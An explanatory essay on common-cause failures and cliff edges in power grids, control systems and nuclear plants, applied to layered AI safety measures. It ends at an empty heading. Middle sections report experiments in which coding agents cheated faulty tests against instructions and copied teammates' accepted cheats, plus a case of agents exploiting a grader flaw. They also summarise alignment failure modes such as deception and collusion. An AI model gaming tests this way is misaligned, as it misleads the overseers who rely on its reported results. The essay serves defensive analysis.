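If a grid has N major components in service, such as power lines, transformers and generators, the N-1 rule requires it to stay within its limits after the sudden loss of any one of them. Operators check this in a computer model by removing each component on its own and comparing the resulting flows and voltages with the limits. If any single loss would exceed a limit, they change the plan in advance, for example by running a different power station. After a real loss, they have a set time, often about half an hour, to adjust the grid so that it could survive another.

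Checking only single losses keeps the work manageable. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single losses but 499,500 possible pairs, and enough spare equipment to survive the loss of any pair would be very expensive. The rule is reasonable if failures are independent, because large double failures are then rare. Suppose a grid has 20 components so large that losing two at once would exceed its reserves, and each fails twice a year at random times. Two would fail within half an hour of each other about once in 11 years, and within one second about once in 20,000 years.

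Some failures are linked, so many operators add a few combinations to the list, such as the loss of two lines that hang from the same pylons. The check also depends on accurate information about what is running, which operators in Ohio lacked before the North American blackout of 2003.

### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

Late on a Friday afternoon, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Such strikes are ordinary, and the line was back in service about 20 seconds later. But within about a second of the strike, the Hornsea wind farm in the North Sea cut its output by 737 megawatts (MW), and a steam turbine supplying 244 MW at the Little Barford gas plant shut down. National Grid ESO, then the system operator, gave these figures in its September 2019 technical report to the regulator Ofgem.

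The operator was holding 1,000 MW of automatic reserve to cover the largest single loss it expected. The two large losses came to 981 MW, which the reserve could just have covered, but small generators on local networks also disconnected. Their protection switches them off if they appear to have been cut off from the main grid, and the disturbance triggered it although they were still connected. About 150 MW disconnected at the lightning strike and about 350 MW more as the grid's frequency fell, which brought the total loss to 1,481 MW. Two gas turbines at Little Barford stopped over the next minute and a half, raising the total to 1,878 MW.

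A grid's frequency falls when generation falls below demand. When the frequency of Britain's grid dropped from its normal 50 hertz to 48.8, automatic load shedding disconnected about 5 percent of demand and the rest of the grid recovered. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), over 1 million customers lost power for nearly an hour.

Two large generators failing independently in the same second would be the once-in-20,000-years event from the example above. Here the lightning set off both failures, along with the loss of the small generators. A planner who listed only large power stations would also have missed the 500 MW lost from small generators.

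### Texas, February 2021

Cold weather can disable far more equipment than a lightning strike can. In February 2021 it froze valves, pipes and instruments at Texas power stations, froze the gas wells that supplied many of those stations, and raised the demand for heating. When the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), cut power to some areas to keep the rest of the grid running, some gas facilities lost electricity, which reduced the fuel supply further.

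The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation published the official inquiry in November 2021. It counted 1,045 generating units in Texas and the south-central states that shut down, failed to start or ran below capacity. Freezing caused 44 percent of these problems, and fuel shortages, mostly of gas, caused another 31 percent. For more than two days, an average of about 34,000 MW of Texas generation was unavailable, nearly half the state's record winter demand.

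ERCOT ordered cuts of up to 20,000 MW, and more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. The grid came close to total collapse. Its frequency, normally 60 hertz, stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes below that level, many more generators would have disconnected to protect themselves.

Failures on this scale are practically impossible if power stations fail independently. On a grid with 100 equal stations, each out of service 10 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, the chance that half are out at once is less than one in a billion trillion. Any reliability calculation that produces a probability this low has probably left out a common cause of failure.

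The Texas freeze was foreseeable. Federal investigators had recommended better winter protection after a similar freeze in 2011. The 2021 inquiry found that 81 percent of the freezing failures happened at temperatures above the units' stated design temperature, so most of them occurred within the bounds the equipment was supposed to handle.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

All of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on a mild, sunny day. The trade site Digital Substation reports that the grid operators' calculations that morning showed the system was N-1 secure. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators published its final report on the blackout in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, describes it as the first overvoltage blackout on the European power system.

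The trouble began about half an hour earlier with two episodes of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung rhythmically up and down. Operators damped them by reconnecting power lines, reducing exports to France and disconnecting some equipment that was holding the voltage down. These standard measures worked, but they also raised the voltage. At 12:32, less than 90 seconds before the grid collapsed, the voltage on the main 400 kilovolt (kV) network was still below 420 kV, well within Spain's limit of 435 kV.

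| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduced output by about 500 MW. Smaller wind and solar units cut another 208 MW, and demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels switched off |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected, a loss of 727 MW |
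| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected, a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:18 to 12:33:21 | Voltage rose sharply in southern Spain and then in Portugal, and generators disconnected in a cascade |
| 12:33:19 to 12:33:22 | The two countries fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding began |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | The links to Morocco and the alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
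| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnected |

### Why each disconnection raised the voltage

Some of the energy in an alternating-current grid, called reactive power, flows back and forth without doing useful work as electric and magnetic fields build up and collapse in every cycle. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A power line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current. If the current halves, the line absorbs a quarter as much but produces about the same amount, so the voltage rises.

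Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* how a plant's disconnection raised the voltage in two ways. The plant stopped absorbing reactive power, and the lines that had carried its output carried less current, so they absorbed less reactive power too. The higher voltage then exceeded other plants' disconnection settings.

A simple model shows how such a loop runs away. Suppose every megawatt that disconnects raises the voltage enough to disconnect another r megawatts. An initial loss L then grows to

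L × (1 + r + r² + …) = L/(1 − r)  if r is below 1

The final loss is twice the initial loss at r = 0.5 and ten times the initial loss at r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the cascade continues until nothing is left to disconnect. The value of r depends on how many plants are close to their disconnection settings, so the same initial loss can be harmless on one day and collapse the grid on another.

### The gap between the limit and the disconnection settings

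Most of Europe runs its 400 kV networks between 380 and 420 kV. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. The margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which plants could lawfully disconnect was therefore zero or 5 kV, about 1 percent. With a 420 kV limit, it would have been 15 or 20 kV.

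Many plants disconnected before the transmission voltage reached 435 kV, so the first equipment to fail did so within the bound, like the canal walls in New Orleans. Bialek notes that transmission voltages in Spain remained below that limit until 12:33:18, by which time more than 2,000 MW had disconnected. Some plants had protection settings below the required level. Others switched off instantly in response to a voltage measured some distance from the point where they joined the grid.

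Spain had equipment available that could have lowered the voltage. At 12:32, only about 58 percent of the capacity of its shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier because voltage dipped during the oscillations, and they had to reconnect each one manually. They had 22 seconds between the Granada disconnection and the loss of synchronism. In France, about half the reactors can connect automatically if the voltage rises fast.

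Load shedding also started as planned, but it was designed for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers removed equipment that absorbed reactive power and reduced the current on the lines, so the voltage rose further. The investigation found that the grid would have collapsed even without load shedding.

### Was this beyond N-1?

Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's statement, attributes the failure to a series of circumstances that "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". They did exceed it if every disconnection counts as a separate loss. But the criterion also requires the grid to withstand the consequences of a single loss. The Granada transformer was a single component, so if its disconnection raised the voltage enough to trigger the other disconnections, an N-1 secure grid should have survived. The number of separate losses is debatable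 because smaller plants had already reduced their output before the transformer disconnected.

A better explanation of how the check went wrong appears in the same statement, where Red Eléctrica says its daily calculations always assumed that generators complied with the rules. On the day, several large conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than required, for which Spanish rules imposed no financial penalty. Most renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, as the regulations required, and did not adjust it in response to voltage. The guarantee from the N-1 calculation applied only to a world model in which plants supplied voltage control and stayed connected, and neither assumption was true.

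Red Eléctrica and the generating companies each have an interest in blaming the other. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, emphasises the operator's role and was paid for by the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa. It counts more than 100 manual switching actions that morning, which it says can make it harder for operators to keep track of the system, and notes that fewer large voltage-controlling generators were running than in recent years. The expert panel, led by people from unaffected grid operators, is more credible than either side, and it found fault with both. Spain's competition regulator opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the large generating companies in April 2026.

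*Black swan* commonly means an event nobody could have foreseen, and *gray rhino* means a large, visible threat that people neglect. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) asks which of these the blackout was. The evidence suggests it was a gray rhino. According to EPRI, Spanish plants had often disconnected because of high voltage before, and the panel found similar root causes in a 2024 incident in south-east Europe. UKERC reports that Red Eléctrica had already identified the lack of voltage control from renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. But nobody seems to have foreseen how quickly the known weaknesses would reinforce one another.

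Official statistics could easily have missed the danger. A copy of part of the panel's report, posted as *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026), shows that voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above normal for 16 seconds. The European incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so Spain had no violation under that definition, even though high voltage caused the blackout.

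### The arithmetic of common causes

The grid failures share a mathematical structure that applies to any system with several layers of protection. Suppose three layers each fail 10 percent of the time and harm occurs only if all three fail. If they are independent, the chance of harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent. Now add a 1 percent chance of an event that defeats all three at once. The total becomes

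0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.011, or about 1.1 percent

The common cause has made harm 11 times as likely. It also limits what more layers can achieve. With n layers that each fail with probability p, and a common cause with probability c, the chance of harm is

c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

A fourth layer reduces the total only from 1.1 to 1.01 percent, and no number of layers can bring it below 1 percent. Keeping the original three layers and halving the chance of the common cause reduces it to 0.6 percent. Once there are a few layers, money is usually better spent on finding and removing the causes of failure they share than on adding another layer.

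Testing the layers separately will not reveal the common cause, because each layer would fail about 10 percent of the time with or without it. Engineers have to test the layers together, and they need about 300 joint tests without a total failure to rule out a total failure rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The tests also have to include the conditions that produce the common cause, since even 300 tests of the Texas gas and power systems in July would not have revealed failures caused by ice.

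### Alignment techniques that may fail together

AI developers often describe their safety measures as defence in depth, meaning several layers that back one another up. Dalrymple and colleagues' example of two filters that miss the same request shows why independence matters for layers outside a model. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about alignment techniques, which developers use to make a model's own behaviour safe. They consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

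- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, often because it makes models less capable.
- **Capability:** models become extremely capable, or their abilities jump suddenly.
- **Deception:** early in its development, a model starts pretending to share its developers' goals.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
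- **Hard evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** good behaviour in training turns into something dangerous in new situations.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation |
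| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, following written principles | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two models argue in front of a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation, and possibly cost |
| Representation engineering | Engineers find and adjust internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, bad generalisation |
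| Iterated amplification | People split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, then train a stronger model on the results | Cost, bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own | Cost, and possibly capability and collusion |

The three techniques that fit most easily into current practice are human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training. They share five of the seven conditions, so combining them may add much less protection than it appears to. If each fails independently 10 percent of the time, all three fail together 0.1 percent of the time. Adding a 5 percent chance that the model is deceptive in a way that defeats all of them raises that to about 5.1 percent. Debate and representation engineering share only bad generalisation, which makes them a better pair in theory, but as far as Dung and Mai know, nobody has yet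 shown that debate can be built into a leading general-purpose model.

The table records the judgements of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory. They count something as a failure condition if it has a "non-negligible chance" of defeating a technique, so two techniques that share a condition will not necessarily always fail together. One condition that occurs often could also matter more than five rare ones. The entries are also open to argument. For example, the table does not list deception or collusion as failure conditions for iterated amplification, although according to the text its models may be prone to both.

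Dung and Mai also leave out protections that do not depend on the model being well behaved, such as monitoring and limits on access. A developer looking for an independent layer should consider these controls before adding another form of training.

### Agents that copy one another's cheating

An AI system can also disturb other AI systems. Developers usually test a model alone, but companies increasingly run many copies of it as a team. If the copies behaved independently, the test result would carry over to the team, just as failure rates for single power stations would describe a grid whose stations had no common causes of failure.

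*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was faulty, so that every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code aimed at particular test inputs. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that would fail or by stopping to report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

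When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of each member's submissions, labeled to show whether the automatic check had accepted them. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

These rates show that a test of single agents can be badly misleading. At a cheating rate of 7 percent, a team of 16 would have about one cheat on average and a 69 percent chance of at least one. If the check accepts one agent's cheat and 94 percent of the others copy it, about 15 of the 16 will cheat in the next round. The developer's test was accurate for the conditions it covered, but they did not include a teammate's successful cheat.

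Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance may act as permission, and that the record also shows agents a method that works. Changing only the label on the same cheat greatly changed how many agents copied it, which is good evidence that permission matters. Agents also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that the method matters too, since it stays visible in the record after a rejection.

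Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours, and none of the work carried an acceptance label. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share after three rounds was 12 percent instead of 30. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

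Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and the results do not apply equally to all models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one, so a good result in one setting may not hold in another. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

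A case at Google DeepMind shows that a cheat can start and spread without anyone planting it. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that a group of AI agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 math problems when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. A way to exploit it spread through the group's shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34. About a quarter of the agents refused to cheat and raised the alarm.

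The shared record in these cases connected agents that a tester had examined separately, and each failure made the next more likely, as happened through the voltage in Spain. The simple cascade model applies here too, with r as the number of further agents who copy each cheat.

### Searching for what is missing from the list

Most engineering methods for finding disturbances before they happen begin with structured questions about a working system. In a hazard and operability study, a team takes each function the system relies on and applies guide words to it, such as "none", "less", "late" and "other than". The words are crude, but they help the team consider failures it would otherwise skip. The table applies them to a function that the Spanish grid needed and to one that a team of AI agents needs.

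| Guide word | Plants and reactors absorb reactive power when voltage rises | Reviewers stop agents from copying cheats |
|---|---|---|
| None | Most renewable plants did not respond to voltage at all | An automatic check accepts the cheat and nobody reviews it |
| Less | Several conventional generators absorbed less than required | The reviewer misses some cheats |
| Late | Operators had to connect the reactors manually | A warning arrives after the check has accepted the cheat. In one of Vaid's experiments, 82 percent of agents then still cheated |
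| Other than | Absorption fell while voltage was rising, because plants were reducing output | The reviewer rejects the cheat, but the record still shows other agents how it works |

All four deviations occurred together in Spain. Analysts who studied each one separately might have judged it tolerable, so the team also has to ask which deviations could occur together and why.

Working backwards from the harm makes such combinations easier to see. In fault tree analysis, engineers put the harm at the top of a diagram, ask what would have to happen immediately before it, and repeat the question for each answer. They mark whether the harm requires all of the events on a branch or only one. The European panel drew such a tree after the blackout, tracing the collapse back to the cascade of disconnections, then to the fast rise in voltage, and then to the thin margin, the unresponsive plants and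 the manual reactors.

An AI developer could start from the failure "sabotaged code reaches customers". This might require an agent to write the code, the tests to pass it and a reviewer to approve it. The developer would then look for anything that appears under more than one branch. If the same model writes the code, the tests and the review, one flaw in that model could defeat all three protections. A shared record, a shared cloud account or a single engineer who can change all the settings might also appear under several branches.

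Looking for shared dependencies is also more practical than checking every combination. A list of 50 disturbances contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, far too many to analyse carefully. By looking for what the disturbances have in common, such as cold weather, a supplier or a piece of software, analysts can find the few combinations that are much more likely than they would be if the disturbances were independent.

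Small incidents can also help reveal unlisted disturbances. The panel recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection in normal operation, because it may reveal a wrong setting that will matter later. The equivalent in a team of AI agents is to investigate even a single accepted cheat, whether or not it did any damage. Investigating every incident takes staff time, and most will turn out to be trivial.

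All these methods depend on what their users know and think to look for. A team can apply guide words only to functions it knows about, and Spain's grid operators could see little of the rooftop solar that switched off in the first minute. The panel drew its tree after the event. Before April 2025, a European engineer working backwards from a blackout would probably have started with a shortage of generation, as the designers of the load-shedding schemes did. Including outsiders and people who would like to see the system fail reduces this problem but does not remove it.

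Past incidents can at least give a rough idea of how incomplete a list is. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a method for estimating the chance that the next incident will have a cause nobody has recorded. The estimate is the number of causes that have occurred exactly once, divided by the total number of incidents. If an operator has 200 incidents on file and 12 of the causes appear only once, the estimate is 12/200, or 6 percent. The method assumes that future incidents will come from the same mix as past ones, and it doesn't estimate how severe a new one might be. An operator who replaces gas plants with solar, or one AI model with another, has changed the mix and needs to start counting again.

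## Testing what happens just past the bound

Some disturbances will exceed a bound or be missing from the list, however carefully engineers search for them. A guarantee does not describe what happens then. In some systems, damage grows in proportion to how far the disturbance exceeds the bound. Others have a cliff edge, a point at which a small further increase in a disturbance causes a large jump in damage.

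Two systems with identical guarantees can behave differently just past the bound. Imagine two pumping stations whose designers have proved that both stay dry in up to 5 metres of water. At the first, water that comes over the wall collects in a yard with drains, and the pumps keep running at 5.1 metres. At the second, the water runs down a stairwell to the switchgear and every pump stops. The proofs only cover depths up to 5 metres, so an engineer can't use them to tell the stations apart. The engineer also needs to know how far above 5 metres the water can rise before each station fails, and how abruptly it fails.

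### Proving a limit on the violation

Control engineers can sometimes prove something about the region past the bound. They describe the safe states with a function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a truck following a car, h could be the actual gap minus the smallest safe gap. In the simplest version, h is a control barrier function if the controller can always choose an action that satisfies

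dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. A system that starts in a safe state therefore stays safe, provided the model is right.

A disturbance can push h down faster than this rule allows. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, deal with this by proving a weaker property. Suppose disturbances of size up to δ lower dh/dt by at most c(δ). Then

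dh/dt ≥ −αh − c(δ)

and h cannot fall below −c(δ)/α. The system is sure to stay in a set slightly larger than the safe one. This set grows with the disturbance, so the size of the violation has a limit too. Engineers call this property input-to-state safety.

In an example from the same paper, a quantity x must stay at or below 2, and it changes at the rate −x + x²(u + d), where u is the control and d the disturbance. One controller does nothing, because x shrinks by itself. Another applies u = −x². With no disturbance, both keep x at or below 2. If a constant disturbance of 1 begins when x is 2, x goes to infinity in about 0.7 units of time under the first controller. Under the second, x cannot pass 2 + 1²/4 = 2.25. The second controller requires much more control effort, applying u = −4 at the edge of the safe set, where the first applies none.

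### A truck that broke its proven limit

*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of the method on a full-size truck. The controller was proven to keep a safe gap behind a car that braked hard, and it did so in simulation, but on the test track it consistently broke the gap requirement. The truck's acceleration lagged behind the controller's commands and differed from them by up to about 4 metres per second squared.

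The team treated the lag as a disturbance of 4.5 metres per second squared and tested nine versions of a more cautious controller designed to allow for it. Five kept the required gap in every run. The worst of the other four fell short of the gap by 1.27 metres, within its proven maximum shortfall of 3.80 metres.

Such a limit can also be too loose to be useful. In the basic version of the method, the limit on the violation is εδ²/(4α), where a smaller ε makes the controller more cautious. With ε = 4, δ = 4.5 and α = 0.1, that is 202.5 metres, although the truck never broke the required gap at this setting. Reducing ε to 0.8 cut the limit to 40.5 metres, but the truck then followed about 50 metres behind the car instead of the intended 25. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) had proposed a better compromise,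 in which the controller becomes more cautious only as the truck nears the edge of the safe set. One version had a limit of 7 metres and added only about 4 metres to the gap.

The theorems behind these figures assume that the controller can apply as much force as it needs. Real brakes and motors have a maximum, and that limit can turn gradual degradation into a cliff edge.

### How an actuator limit creates a cliff edge

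Suppose the position x of a machine must stay at or above 0, and that it changes at the rate

dx/dt = u + d

where the controller pushes with u = 1 − 0.5x. At x = 0 the push is 1, so x cannot drop below 0 as long as d is −1 or higher. That is the bound.

If d is −1.2, x falls until the push balances the disturbance at x = −0.4, where 1 − 0.5x − 1.2 = 0. For any constant d below −1, the machine settles at x = 2(1 + d), so each further drop of 0.1 in d lowers that resting point by 0.2.

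Now suppose the motor cannot push harder than 1.1. The guarantee does not change, because the controller never needs more than 1 while x is at or above 0. But at d = −1.2 the push reaches its maximum when x is −0.2. From there x falls at 0.1 per second for as long as the disturbance lasts.

| Disturbance d | Final position, no limit on the push | Final position, push of at most 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
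| −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.05 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| −1.10 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| −1.15 | −0.3 | None: x falls at 0.05 per second |
| −1.20 | −0.4 | None: x falls at 0.1 per second |

The actuator limit puts a cliff edge at d = −1.1, only 0.1 past the bound. A verifier that checks only the safe states would never find it. An engineer who found it could fit a motor with a maximum push of 1.5, which would move the cliff edge to d = −1.5 without changing the proof.

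The duration of the exceedance also matters. After a minute at d = −1.2, x is about −6. The machine climbs back when the disturbance stops, so a two-second exceedance would do little harm. Other systems, such as a switchboard that has been under water for two seconds, do not recover even after the water drains.

### Two earthquakes and a tsunami

In July 2007 a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck close to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a seven-reactor TEPCO plant on Japan's west coast. The peak acceleration at the base of Unit 1 was 680 centimetres per second squared, about 2.5 times the design value of 273. The running reactors shut down automatically. A transformer caught fire, a little radioactive water leaked into the sea, and no reactor restarted for almost two years. But IAEA inspectors found the safety equipment in much better condition than they would have expected after such strong shaking.

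In August 2011 a magnitude 5.8 earthquake shook the North Anna plant in Virginia. The peak acceleration was about 0.26 g, roughly twice the design value of 0.12 g for structures on rock. Both reactors shut down, and the plant lost outside power and ran on diesel generators. Inspectors found no significant damage to safety systems. Of the 27 upright casks of spent fuel stored outdoors, 25 slid, by at most 4.5 inches. The reactors restarted in November.

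One reason for these outcomes is that engineers make cautious assumptions at many stages of seismic design, and the resulting margins multiply. If they overestimate the load or underestimate the strength by a factor of 1.25 at each of four stages, the structure can withstand about 1.25⁴, or 2.4, times its design load. Steel also bends before it breaks. Another reason is that peak acceleration doesn't fully measure how damaging an earthquake is. The strong shaking at North Anna lasted only a few seconds, and a longer earthquake with the same peak would have strained the plant more.

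At Fukushima Daiichi, both the shaking and the tsunami exceeded the original design assumptions, according to *IAEA Fukushima Report* (2015), NucNet's summary of the agency's findings. The emergency power supply withstood the shaking but not the water. A flood just below door level does almost no damage to the equipment inside, but a slightly higher one can reach every switchboard in the basement. The plant therefore had a margin beyond its design assumptions for shaking but a cliff edge for flooding.

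Surviving an event beyond the design basis shows only that the margin was at least that large. The engineers at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa learned that Unit 1 could withstand that earthquake's shaking, which was 2.5 times its design motion, but not whether it would have withstood three times the design motion.

### Nuclear rules for events beyond the design basis

Regulators now ask for some protection past the bound. Since 2012 the IAEA's requirements for reactor design have included "design extension conditions", which are accidents more severe than those in the design basis, including some in which the fuel melts. Designers have to show that the plant would keep radioactive releases within acceptable limits, but they may use realistic estimates instead of the pessimistic ones required for design-basis accidents.

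After the Fukushima accident, several countries ran "stress tests", which NucNet describes as reassessments of plants against extreme natural hazards at their own sites. In the European Union's tests in 2011 and 2012, operators had to assume that their lines of defence failed one after another, however unlikely that was. They reported how high a flood or how strong an earthquake the plant could withstand before its fuel was damaged, and how long it could last without power or cooling water. They also had to look for cliff edges, such as the moment when water tops a dike or batteries run out. The tests were mostly calculations and inspections, so their results depend on the models used.

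The United States concentrated on portable equipment. In 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to be able to cope indefinitely without its installed sources of alternating current (AC). Operators bought pumps, generators and hoses that workers can move where they are needed. The current regulation, eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, requires operators to plan for the simultaneous loss of all AC power and normal access to cooling water. They must be able to keep the reactor cores and spent fuel pools cool and the containment buildings intact across the whole site, and to bring in outside help.

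The regulation does not list the events that might cause this damage. During the consultation, several people asked the commission to add specific threats, such as cyberattacks on the grid, solar storms and explosions in nearby gas pipelines. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), the notice that introduced the final rule, explains that the commission declined because events beyond the design basis have no natural limit. The commission instead told operators to start from a severe state of damage, whatever the cause.

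### Is this only a second bound behind the first?

A sceptic might object that all of this only moves the problem. A plant that can withstand a 12-metre flood instead of a 10-metre one still has a bound, and a 13-metre flood can still come. The mathematical results are also bounded. Kolathaya and Ames prove theirs only for disturbances up to a certain size, and they find the unlimited version less interesting because a huge disturbance could carry the system far into the unsafe region. Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment*, prove limits for a polishing robot whose exact properties are uncertain, but they too assume a maximum disturbance.

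The NRC's approach suggests that some protections work whatever the cause of a failure. A portable generator, for example, supplies power whether a flood, an earthquake or an ice storm brought down the grid. Engineers can list the few functions a plant must never lose, even though nobody can list everything that might cause their loss.

The reply is sound only if the backup survives the event. The US regulation requires operators to protect the portable equipment "reasonably" against natural events, but only events no larger than those in the plant's design basis. A flood high enough to make the portable pumps necessary might therefore destroy them too. Suppose a flood exceeds the design level once in 1,000 years on average, and the portable pumps fail one time in ten for unrelated reasons. If the pumps are stored on high ground, the plant loses all its pumps about once in 10,000 years. If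 they are stored at the design flood level, it loses them all about once in 1,000 years, as often as it would without the portable pumps.

An earlier draft of the commission's rule would have avoided this by requiring operators to take into account the flood and earthquake hazards they had spent years recalculating with modern methods. Power Magazine reports that the NRC ordered 33 plants to do detailed seismic risk assessments because the new hazard exceeded the design basis. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says in its statement *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* that about two-thirds of US plants faced flood hazards greater than their original design allowed for. At the Palisades plant in Michigan, the new flood height for intense local rain was more than 25 feet above the old one.

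In January 2019 the commission's majority removed the requirement. Gardner (2019) reports that the vote split along party lines and that Commissioner Jeff Baran, a Democrat, accused the Republicans of discarding years of staff work. In a letter to the Senate, which the NRC (2019) released, he called the decision a "complete U-turn" and said it let operators prepare only for outdated hazards.

The majority answered that the original design levels were adequate, because engineers had calculated them cautiously, and that the NRC could still order changes at individual plants. The NRC told its staff to keep deciding case by case whether a new hazard estimate justified changing, suspending or revoking a licence. Cost was also a consideration, with an estimated present value of about $141 million for the NRC's earlier draft and $7.2 million for the final rule, a difference of about $2 million per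 site.

Baran has the better argument. Case-by-case orders can fix the worst sites, but equipment meant for events beyond the design basis should not be protected only against events within it. Two million dollars is also a small sum for a nuclear plant.

The damage that operators plan for is also a bound. Several people asked the NRC to make operators plan for the loss of direct current as well, because losing it left the operators at Fukushima unable to read their instruments. The NRC's guidance lets operators assume in their main analysis that the batteries still work. It adds contingencies for worse cases, such as sending workers to run steam-driven pumps by hand and read instruments with portable meters. Workers need practice to carry these out, but the final rule dropped a proposed requirement for drills. The guidance recommends a drill every eight years. One commenter on the proposal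 wanted drills at least every three years, because skills fade.

Every protection has a limit, as the sceptic says, but a second layer is still worth having if its limit depends on something different from the first, such as high ground instead of a wall. Similarly, an AI agent that can spend at most $1,000 a day cannot lose more than that in a day, whether the cause is an attacker, a misunderstood instruction or a fault in its training. This holds only if the agent cannot raise the cap or open a second account, which a bank can check much more easily than a developer can list every reason an agent might misbehave.

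### Running the same test on an AI system

Developers can look for cliff edges by violating one assumption at a time, by increasing amounts, and plotting the harm against the size of the violation. They first need a way to measure how far each assumption has been violated.

| Assumption | What testers increase | Harm to plot |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images resemble the test images | Density of fog | Share of obstacles that the vehicle misses |
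| Attackers make few attempts | Attempts per harmful request | Share of requests that succeed |
| Other agents follow the rules | Number of planted cheaters | Share of the remaining agents that cheat |
| Reviewers catch bad code | Share of bad code that they let through | Cost of the faults that reach users |
| The model cannot reach other machines | Number of decoy machines within its reach | Number that it alters without permission |

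Testers begin inside the bound to get a baseline, then go slightly past it, and then well past it. They should change nothing else, or they will not know which violation caused the harm. Because the purpose is to make the system fail, they also need to work in an isolated copy of it, with decoys in place of real accounts and machines.

The spacing between test levels limits how precisely the tests can locate a cliff edge. If a developer tests a vehicle with visibility of 200, 100 and 50 metres and it fails only at 50, the cliff edge could be anywhere between 50 and 100. The developer can then test at the midpoint and repeat this in whichever half contains the cliff edge. Four more levels would locate it to within about 3 metres.

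Testers also need enough runs at each level. With 100 runs, a true failure rate of 10 percent will usually be measured as somewhere between 4 and 16 percent, so a small rise between two levels may be due to chance. After the highest level, testers should return to the baseline and check whether the harm goes away, as it does for the machine with the weak motor but not for the flooded switchboard. They can then test violations in pairs, starting with those that share a cause.

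The shape of the curve affects what the developer should do next. If harm rises gradually, the developer can decide how much is tolerable and use the curve to find how far past the bound the system can go. If there is a cliff edge, the developer should first find out what fails there, since the fix may be cheap, as it was with the motor. Until then, the bound should stay well short of the cliff edge.

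### What robustness studies show

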